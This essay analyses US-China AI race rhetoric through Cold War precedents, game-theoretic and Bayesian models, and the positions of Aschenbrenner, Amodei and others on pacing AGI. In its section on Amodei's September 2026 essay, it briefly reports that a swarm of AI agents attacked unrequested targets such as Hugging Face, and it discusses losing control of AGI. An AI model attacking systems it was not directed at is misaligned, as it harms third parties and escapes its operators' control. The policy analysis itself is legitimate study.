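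*Please Don't Win the AI Race* points out that the Soviet Union could tolerate falling any distance behind the United States because its nuclear weapons protected it, but would have had to act if the United States had begun building a device that could stop all Soviet missiles. China might see an American superintelligence as that kind of device. Karl Mueller argues in the Perry World House collection that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong, so China might feel threatened even if Fearon is right to doubt that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

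Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make racing sensible also give a state that expects to lose a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. A speaker who convinced two rival governments of the size of the prize would therefore give the weaker one a motive for war. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are currently likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive attack less likely but also makes them careless about losing control of it.

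Speeches can make the dilemma worse by suggesting a motive for a country's AI buildup. A Chinese official could conclude from new American data centers that companies want to sell software, but that is harder to argue after the American president has said that "whoever wins AI, wins!". Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark by an unnamed person, but it suggests that race talk can weaken the people on the other side who favor caution.

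### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the alarm over DeepSeek with the alarm over Sputnik. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and a rocket that could put a satellite in orbit could also carry a warhead to America. The fear that followed, of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, is the best-documented case of how talk about a rival's lead can affect a country.

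A month after Sputnik, a committee chaired by H. Rowan Gaither warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended raising the planned number of American intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. The report was secret, but its main conclusions reached the newspapers within weeks. Other people then produced their own numbers:

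| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 |
| --- | --- |
| Joint intelligence estimate, August 1958 | Possibly 500, or by 1962 at the latest |
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist, August 1958 | 1,000 |
| Air Force, August 1960 | About 200 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | About 50 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number | 4 |

The services' 1960 estimates of Soviet missiles closely matched their own interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new U.S. missiles, expected four times as many Soviet missiles as the Army and Navy did. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth, but they were competing with the Air Force for money, and their estimates may have been just as self-interested.

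Others also gained from claims of a missile gap. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who wanted to be president, made the gap his cause, and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 campaign. Missile manufacturers won large contracts. Khrushchev gained for a time, because his imaginary missiles gave weight to his demands that the Western powers leave Berlin.

Eisenhower suspected that there was no gap. American U-2 spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956, and their photographs showed no large missile force, although they covered only part of the country. He didn't want to reveal this evidence, so he could not answer his critics properly.

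The buildup continued even after evidence showed that the missile gap did not exist. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defense secretary, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The next month Kennedy asked Congress to pay for more missile submarines and for factories that could make Minuteman missiles twice as fast. By September, satellite photographs had confirmed that there was no gap. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. By one account, White House staff argued that 450 Minutemen would serve about as well as 950, and McNamara agreed but thought Congress would not accept fewer than 950.

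McNamara gave another explanation in 1967. He said that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, so the United States built a large arsenal as insurance. He admitted that the arsenal would not have needed to be so large if the United States had had better information about Soviet plans. He thought the American buildup had in turn affected those plans.

In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that the United States was far ahead. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of intercontinental ones. The Soviet Union then built so fast that a 1972 arms agreement froze its force at about 1,600 intercontinental missiles, compared with 1,054 American ones. The imaginary gap probably helped create a real one, though Soviet leaders would have wanted many more than four missiles anyway.

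Khrushchev's boasts caused much of the missile gap scare, so the race that followed can't be blamed on American talk alone. Chinese leaders have boasted far less about AGI. The scare also had some good results. Congress paid for science education and created NASA, and missile submarines were so hard to find that neither side could hope to win by striking first.

An exaggeration about AGI might last longer than the missile gap did. Satellites could count missile launchers, but Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI systems that way, and that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often misleading. If an official claimed that China had a secret AGI project, photographs could not disprove the claim.

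### The argument that race talk fulfils itself

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the risks of a race narrative from the risks of an actual race. The distinction matters because talk of a race might turn ordinary competition into one. Ó hÉigeartaigh developed this idea in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), and Rendall and colleagues adopted it. The argument depends on four claims: China is not now racing to build superintelligence, the story that it is racing comes mainly from Americans, this story changes American policy, and China will respond by racing.

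The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, at least on public policy. Transformer finds no reference to AGI or superintelligence in China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, which focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI. Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize control of the country's computing power, as a serious state-led AGI project would require. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. But a secret Chinese project would leave little trace in public plans, and Chinese companies may be spending less than American ones because they have less money and fewer advanced chips.

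Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the race narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The lobbying record supports him. But American worry rose sharply in 2017 after China announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, so the early talk of a race was partly a reaction to that announcement. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that race rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitions.

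The budgets, contracts and campaigns described above support the third claim, although officials could have wanted much of that spending for other reasons.

The last claim is the weakest. Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that an us-versus-them message gives China a reason to join a race. Rendall and colleagues write that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. They do not identify a Chinese decision that American race talk caused.

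The critics' evidence that China isn't racing counts against their prediction that talk of a race will cause one. If Americans have been talking loudly about a race since 2017 and China still hasn't joined one, then about nine years of such talk have not drawn it in. The talk may work slowly, or only when it comes from a president. Chinese leaders may also pay more attention to American actions than words. So far, there is better evidence that race talk makes the United States race than that it makes China race.

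Much of this case also comes from a small group of connected writers. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper and wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Transformer's article is based largely on a paper he wrote with the article's author and others, and Rendall and colleagues quote him. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

### The case that the contest is real

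China certainly competes in AI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced his company's path to artificial superintelligence. *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes NBC's report on the announcement as a challenge to the view that China cares only about practical uses of AI. Alibaba's ambition is not government policy, but the company could hardly pursue such a large goal for long if Beijing objected.

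Chinese models have also become very good. According to Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?*, citing Stanford's AI Index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Private investment in AI was about 23 times higher in the United States than in China in 2025, but that ratio exaggerates the difference because it leaves out Chinese government funds. Between 2000 and 2023, those funds invested an amount in AI firms equal to about 64 per cent of American private investment in 2025. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, puts the American lead at two to three months but argues that China competes mostly on price and widespread use. If so, the two countries are competing for different things.

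Some analysts think the rivalry comes from what the two governments want. The think tank NIPP holds that China has "revisionist intentions", meaning that it wants to change the international order, and that Washington was too slow to notice. It criticizes the Action Plan for mentioning China only twice. On this view, the conflict would continue even if politicians stopped using the word "race". The historian Niall Ferguson also treats the race as a fact. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between the superpowers, slowed only by money and physical limits.

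*Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favor racing often claim China would race whatever America did. That is a strong claim about a government that has not visibly begun to race. If it were true, talk of a race would do no harm abroad.

Verity Harding writes in an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) that competition between nations over AI is inevitable, but that presenting it as an arms race can be counterproductive because it encourages nationalism. Her position is easier to defend than the claim that there is no race, because it doesn't depend on what the Chinese government is doing in secret.

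Describing AGI as a prize also gets attention that other warnings do not. Even Werner accepts that an us-versus-them message mobilizes government support. A minister who dismisses runaway AI as science fiction may still want to stop Chinese spies from stealing an American model, and the same security measures would make it harder for terrorists to get it. In 2021 a US national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt warned about China's progress in AI and called for more research money and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The government restricted exports of advanced chips and equipment the following year. But the commission had also asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, so a speaker who cites China to get attention cannot be sure that the money will go to security rather than faster development.

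Staying silent about a rival's plans can also be dangerous. In the 1930s Winston Churchill overstated the size of the German air force, but he was right that Germany was preparing for war, and the fighters and radar that Britain built helped save it in 1940. Jervis distinguished between rivals who arm out of fear and rivals who arm to expand. An arms buildup provokes a fearful rival but may deter an aggressive one. People often disagree about race talk because they disagree about which kind of rival China is.

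In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps makes the less familiar argument that a faster and more open race might be safer. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other can do. The missile gap partly supports her argument, because uncertainty did much of the damage and satellites helped end that uncertainty. But a government in a race has good reasons to hide its progress, so the race is likely to become faster without becoming more open.

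### Telling a cause from a reflection

Race talk and Chinese investment would both grow as AI improved, even if neither affected the other, so finding that they rose together would be little evidence that one caused the other. Talk can also be a response to events. The alarm over DeepSeek, for example, was clearly a reaction to a model that already existed.

More useful evidence would come from moments when American talk changed suddenly but the technology did not, such as the publication of the Action Plan. If Beijing began concentrating computing power or putting AGI into its official plans soon afterwards, and earlier trends did not predict it, that would suggest the talk had mattered. Wu's superintelligence speech came two months after the Action Plan, but it may not have been a response, because Alibaba had already announced 380 billion yuan of spending on AI and cloud computing that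 February.

Researchers would also have to separate the effects of American rhetoric from the effects of American policy. Washington has restricted China's access to chips since 2022, which gives Beijing a reason to build up its own industry whatever American politicians say. American leaders kept talking about winning even as the government loosened those restrictions by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If Chinese efforts slowed when the controls loosened, then softer speeches alone would probably achieve little.

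Chinese internal records would be the best evidence, because they might show officials citing American statements as a reason to speed up, but those records are closed. Until they open, interviewers could ask Chinese advisers more systematically about experiences like the one Sacks heard about in Shanghai, including which American statements people quoted in arguments and which side won.

The effect on American safety rules is easier to study. State legislatures consider many AI bills, and opponents mention China in only some of the debates. Researchers could compare similar bills to see whether they fail more often when opponents mention China. Lobbyists probably save that argument for the bills they most want to stop, so researchers would have to account for this.

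## Messages that call for leading in order to make AGI safe

Some of the people who most want the United States to stay ahead of China are also afraid of AGI. Their message combines both concerns, and officials have reason to like it because it lets them take the danger seriously without giving up the race.

### The argument, premise by premise

The hybrid argument has five premises:

1. AGI is dangerous, and a careless developer could lose control of it.
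2. Somebody will build it, whatever one's own country does.
3. A rival's version would be worse, because the rival would be less careful or would use it to dominate others.
4. A lead gives the country in front time to work on safety.
5. The leader will spend that time on safety.

The first three give a government a reason to want to be first. Without the last two, nothing in the argument shows that being first would make AGI safe.

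The payoff model can represent the third premise if the danger depends on who builds AGI. As before, winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −100. Suppose a rival's AGI would cause a catastrophe 30 per cent of the time and one's own only 10 per cent. Standing aside while the rival builds it is worth −37, while racing with an 80 per cent chance of winning is worth −8.2. Standing aside becomes the better choice only if competition makes both sides far more careless. For example, if racing raised the risk to 40 per cent for one's own AGI and 50 per cent for the rival's, it would be worth −38.2, slightly worse than standing aside.

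So the argument can hold even with a lot of haste if the second premise is true. But mutual restraint is still worth zero, and the rival might hold back if it saw its opponent do so. With the original risks of 10 and 30 per cent, a government should hold back only if it is at least 78 per cent confident that the rival will do the same, compared with 35 per cent in the earlier stag hunt. A government that thinks its rival is reckless therefore needs much more trust in it before it should stop.

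### The main texts

The best-known example is *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence to the technological advantage that won the Gulf War in 100 hours of ground fighting. He expects China to compete by building power stations faster and stealing American algorithms, so he wants strict security at the laboratories.

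He also wants a lead for safety reasons. Controlling superhuman systems might require a delay of, say, six months at the most dangerous point. A country two years ahead could wait that long and still be ahead, but he thinks a country two months ahead would almost certainly keep racing.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that understood the danger of superintelligence would also understand its military value, and that a government that secretly broke the treaty might gain a permanent advantage within months. He considers the nuclear agreements of the 1980s more stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so cheating could gain little. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful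 benefits and a promise of noninterference.

Dario Amodei reached a similar position from a more hopeful starting point. His *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is mostly about the good that AI could do. He favored an "entente strategy" in international politics, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as pressure and access to AI's benefits as an incentive, until even its opponents preferred joining to competing. A few months later, in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compared powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, all as able as Nobel Prize winners.

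By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was writing mainly about the dangers. He still thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable, because authoritarian countries would continue and he saw no way to persuade them not to. He wanted to deny them chips for a few years so that democracies could use the extra time to build AI more carefully. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with him about export controls but thought the adversarial framing was unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

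Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept much of the same picture of danger and rivalry, but they don't rely on a lead for safety. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a bid for monopoly would invite sabotage. Rivals could begin by spying on training runs and secretly disrupting them, go on to cyberattacks and finally bomb data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They still want the United States to compete, for instance by making more of its own chips, but fear of sabotage is supposed to keep every state from rushing for a monopoly.

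Under their plan, restraint depends less on who is ahead. But each government would need to know roughly how far the other had got and what the other would treat as a bid for dominance. A government that guessed wrong could bomb an ordinary data center, or wait until sabotage no longer worked.

### What Amodei asked for in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) changed his mind about slowing down and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

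He proposes "pacing", which he distinguishes from halting. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. He sets out three steps:

- Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need their governments' help, since competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
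- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step has four levels, which Aditya Sinha describes in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and the highest is a full pause. Level 3 is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modeled on the Cold War's SALT agreements. Sinha objects that no satellite could check such a limit, because a data center where an AI is training its successor looks like any other from outside. Amodei himself thinks an agreement on a full pause is unlikely.

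*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if China avoided those risks, he thinks it would be able to dominate democracies militarily.

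Amodei therefore wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei wants Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. He also wants stronger protection against the theft of models and against unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on a better one's answers (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

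In the same essay, Anthropic's CEO writes that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Beijing called the essay containment, and Trump refused to slow down.

Sinha complains that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two requests are compatible if China slows by more than the United States does. Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, which is true only if an agreement or the chip controls hold China back, since otherwise each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month.

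### How much time a lead buys

If the United States is seven months ahead and China keeps developing AI at its usual speed, American companies could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before China caught up. Either way, they would reach any given level of capability seven months later than otherwise, so the lead alone allows at most seven extra months for safety work.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Most of the leading Chinese models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were about 4 to 8 months behind closed ones.

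Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", and a seven-month lead would provide a little over half of the first year. It would cover Aschenbrenner's six-month delay, but the lead he called healthy is more than three times as long. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief put the American lead at only two to three months, close to the case in which Aschenbrenner thought there would be no margin for safety.

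American companies could take the extra time Amodei wants without being overtaken only if China slowed down too. The table shows how far below its usual pace China would have to stay, on average. The figures are based on a seven-month American lead and two guesses at how soon American companies would reach a dangerous level if they did not slow down.

| Dangerous level reached at normal US speed | Extra time for safety | Time China would need at its usual speed | Slowdown China would need |
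| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In 12 months | 12 months | 19 months | 21% |
| In 12 months | 24 months | 19 months | 47% |
| In 24 months | 12 months | 31 months | 14% |
| In 24 months | 24 months | 31 months | 35% |

The slowdown would have to start at once, but new chip controls take time to work because the chips already in China keep running. The controls would help least if serious danger is less than a year away, which is the situation Amodei fears most. American policy in September was also looser than he wanted. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that the administration had held back from tougher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia. The administration had to consider that Beijing could cut off the rare earths used in American missiles and drones. In November, however, it restricted remote access to some advanced chips.

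The lead might last longer than this arithmetic suggests, because Chinese developers learn from American models. If American companies slowed to half speed and this alone slowed China to three-quarters speed, the seven-month lead would last 28 months and provide 14 months of extra time. But a government could not count on this, since Chinese companies also make their own advances.

Neither estimate was designed to show how long the United States could safely pause. They cover released models and leave out the unreleased ones companies have. They rely largely on test scores, which don't show whether a country has enough chips to run millions of copies of a model or can turn it into a weapon. Bauschard points out that one country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more of its factories. The gap between open and closed models is only a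 rough guide to the gap between the two countries, because some American models are open and some Chinese ones are closed.

The estimates are also limited because they measure how long ago American models could do what Chinese models can do now. A government considering a pause needs to know how long China will take to match today's American models, and that time could be quite different if AI is speeding up its own development. Both estimates were published before the acceleration that Amodei says began in the summer of 2026.

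How long safety work will take is even less certain. Amodei's figure of a year or two is his judgment of how much time would greatly reduce the risk. If alignment takes ten years, none of the estimated leads would be long enough.

### Whether a lead would make AGI safer

In October 2024, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the entente strategy a delusion. He argued that people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whichever country built it first would lose control of it. He called the competition a suicide race. He wanted the United States and China, each out of self-interest, to stop their own companies from building AGI and to keep developing AI tools that people could control.

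Amodei could reply that safety researchers learn most from the newest models. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, but that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. Anyone who wants to use a lead for safety has to believe something like this. Tegmark and Amodei disagree largely about how quickly research can solve the problem, and a better description of the Chinese threat would not settle that.

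A reply to Aschenbrenner from the Future of Life Institute similarly objects that if an American race might kill everyone, including Americans, even a government that strongly fears Chinese dominance may do better to seek limits with China. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September summit that the two countries could together create the time that safety work needs. That time would not be limited to the length of anyone's lead, but gaining it would require the trust that hybrid messages treat as unrealistic.

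Katzke and Futerman object in *The Manhattan Trap* that an approaching American victory would give China a reason to attack first. Bauschard similarly says that an overwhelming lead could look to China like "a closing window". Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since he expects strong incentives for first strikes and wants to offer China a deal to avoid a desperate attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer once the United States was sure to win. China would then have to trust a country with complete military superiority to keep its promise of noninterference, with no way to enforce it. Chinese leaders who saw this coming might prefer to act while they still could.

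Some of Bauschard's criticism is less persuasive. He thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon in the passage on China. But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects might either lose control of AI or keep control and use it to dominate others, and a person can reasonably fear both.

### Who would spend the lead

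The fifth premise, that the leader will use its time for safety, has the least support. A country's lead is also hard to use for safety because several companies share it. Suppose the best American company is seven months ahead of China but only one month ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it stops for three months, it loses first place at home long before China catches up. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic made this point about itself in June 2026, saying that a pause by one company would mostly hand leadership to whoever continued.

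Amodei's second step is meant to solve this problem, and a government could also solve it by issuing an order. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a mandatory temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally. The group thinks the US government could impose pacing today with little preparation. An administration that talks mainly about winning would be unlikely to do so.

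The sender's position makes the promise harder to believe. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei says his company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but argues that by racing to superintelligence it also pushes others to race. A company's past sacrifices are some evidence of what it would do with a lead, although stopping on the verge of superintelligence would be a far greater sacrifice than delaying a product. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since it did not become more careful when Germany's defeat was in sight.

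Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism". He means that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead and that it must not bungle the job. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that this story helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who thought that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to humanity because they treated those threats as matters of national defense.

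Aschenbrenner could answer that governments would notice AGI's military value on their own. The record since 2024 doesn't fully support him or his critics. The US-China commission recommended a crash program five months after his essay appeared, but Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that looser export controls don't fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

A hybrid message can also weaken support for cooperation on the sender's own side. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci objects to Amodei's language. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to working with it against common threats. He accepts that export controls may be sound policy but would put less emphasis on them and more on what both sides could lose. The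 study concerned the public, so it is weak evidence about how officials would respond.

### NATO's offer in 1979

Governments have combined arming with an offer of restraint before. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO's ministers decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983. In the same communiqué they offered to negotiate limits on such missiles on both sides and said they would review how many they needed in light of the results. People called it the "dual-track" decision.

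Moscow could read in the offer what NATO planned to deploy, when deployment would begin and what might reduce it. The offer was this explicit partly because several European allied governments doubted that their voters would accept the missiles without a serious attempt to negotiate them away. In November 1981 President Reagan simplified the terms further by offering to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its comparable missiles.

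Moscow refused, and its negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. The treaty that eliminated both sides' missiles came four years later, after Gorbachev had taken power, so an explicit offer was not enough by itself. The deployment also increased Soviet fears of a surprise attack during one of the tensest years of the Cold War. Arming in order to negotiate was therefore risky even with a clear offer.

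AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* also proposes two tracks for AI, with the United States competing with China while cooperating on shared dangers. To match NATO's 1979 decision, Washington would also have to say what it would stop doing, and in return for what. Sinha's account of Amodei's four levels does not include a point at which the chip controls would end. Aschenbrenner describes an exchange, but he would wait until the race was practically over, whereas NATO made its offer four years before the missiles arrived.

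NATO could also remove its missiles and destroy them while Soviet inspectors watched, but a country can't give up what it has learned from training a model. Chip controls are easier to bargain with. Washington could publish the number of chips it would license each year if Chinese developers admitted outside evaluators, and stop issuing licenses if they shut the evaluators out. It could not easily recover chips already delivered, so it would probably want to start with a small number.

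## Why a rival hears a call for restraint as containment

A freeze on AI development would keep every country roughly where it is, so the country in front would stay in front. A leading state might propose one either because it sincerely fears losing control of AGI or only because it wants to stop others from catching up. A rival can't tell from the proposal alone which motive is behind it.

A proposal for restraint can look more suspicious when the lead of the state making it is shrinking, because that is when freezing the lead would help it most. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes the Chinese telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks this explains the American calls of September 2026. When staying ahead gets harder, he said, "you want everyone else to slow down". But the progress that narrows a lead also makes AI more dangerous, so a sincere state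 would probably call for restraint at about the same time.

### How much a message should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a rival should learn from a message. Suppose a rival government initially sees a 30 per cent chance that the leading state is sincere. The figures in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

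| Message | Sincere states that would send it | Other states that would send it | Rival's belief in sincerity afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bare call for restraint | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| A call joined to limits on the rival's chips | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| A costly offer that binds both sides | 60% | 5% | 84% |

In a hypothetical group of 100 leading states, 30 are sincere. A bare call for restraint would come from 27 of those 30 and from 42 of the other 70, so a rival that hears one should put the chance that the caller is sincere at 27/69, or 39 per cent. Repeating the call would add very little evidence, since a state willing to make it once would be willing to make it ten times.

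When the call for restraint includes chip limits, 9 sincere states and 42 others would make it, so the rival's belief that the caller is sincere falls from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent. A sincere state might well want chip limits, to gain time for safety work. But even if sincere states were as likely as the others to ask for them, the rival's belief would stay at 30 per cent rather than rise.

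The last message is a costly signal, which has to hurt an insincere sender more than a sincere one. American chip controls cost American chipmakers sales in China, but a government bent on containment would happily accept that, so the lost sales prove nothing about its motives. If a state offered to stop at the same point as its rival and admit the rival's inspectors, a sincere state would give up some secrecy, while a state that wanted dominance would have to give up that goal. The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. If 20 per cent of insincere states would make the offer, perhaps expecting a refusal, the rival should be only 56 per cent sure that the offer is sincere.

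These beliefs can determine whether a government races. In the earlier stag hunt, restraint was the better choice once a government was more than 35 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If every sincere state held back and no other did, a government hearing a bare call would be just over 35 per cent confident, and one hearing the call with chip limits would be well under. A government that thought its rival's AGI would be much less safe than its own needed 78 per cent confidence, which only the costly offer would give it.

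In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that such moves reassured the West because a government planning to attack would not have given up the means to do it. Even so, the incoming Bush administration spent its first months reviewing whether to believe him.

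### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that no country should have them. The idea came from a report published in March by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its most influential scientist. They wanted an international authority to own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. No country could then legally run such a plant itself, so finding one that did would be enough to warn the others.

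Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch kept the authority but added punishments for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto them. Acheson thought this addition pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

The main difficulty was the order of steps. Countries would first agree on a system of control and put it into operation, which meant opening their uranium deposits and industry to the authority. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over the rest of its knowledge only once the controls were working, and Baruch gave no date for this. In the meantime, the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources and given up its own project while the United States kept its monopoly.

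Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal that reversed the order of the steps. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy their stocks within three months. They would punish violations under their own laws and discuss further controls afterwards, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. Under these terms the United States would have given up its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build them.

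An insincere government could have made either offer at little risk to itself. The United States could have proposed Baruch's order of steps to keep its monopoly, and the Soviet Union could have proposed Gromyko's to gain time to finish its bomb. Each government therefore had little reason to think better of the other after hearing its plan. The United States also tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, while the delegates were still talking. On 30 December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out.

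Historians disagree about how sincere either side was. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. Gregg Herken's 1980 book *The Winning Weapon*, whose title comes from Baruch's speech, showed how much American officials hoped to gain from their monopoly. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko went further in 2008, arguing that the discovery of Soviet atomic spies had turned Washington against sharing control and that Washington expected Moscow to refuse its offer. David Holloway has argued that Stalin was determined to have a bomb and that a better American offer would probably not have stopped him.

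Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. A president who wanted disarmament but feared cheating could have written that, and so could one who wanted to keep the bomb. The question of whether "the United States" was sincere may also have no single answer. Acheson and Lilienthal probably meant what they proposed, but Moscow had to judge the government that would carry out the plan.

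### Beijing's answers to Amodei

In his essay of September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for a slower pace and tighter limits on China's access to chips, a combination that resembles the second message in the table. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that the limits would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He asked for containment openly, so Chinese readers had to infer only whether his fear of AI was real or a pretext.

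The Foreign Ministry's warning against "fearmongering" was the most authoritative answer and also the mildest. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was answering a question about Amodei's essay, though some press accounts present the warning as a reply to Trump. In the remarks it quotes, Guo neither denied that AI was dangerous nor used the word "containment".

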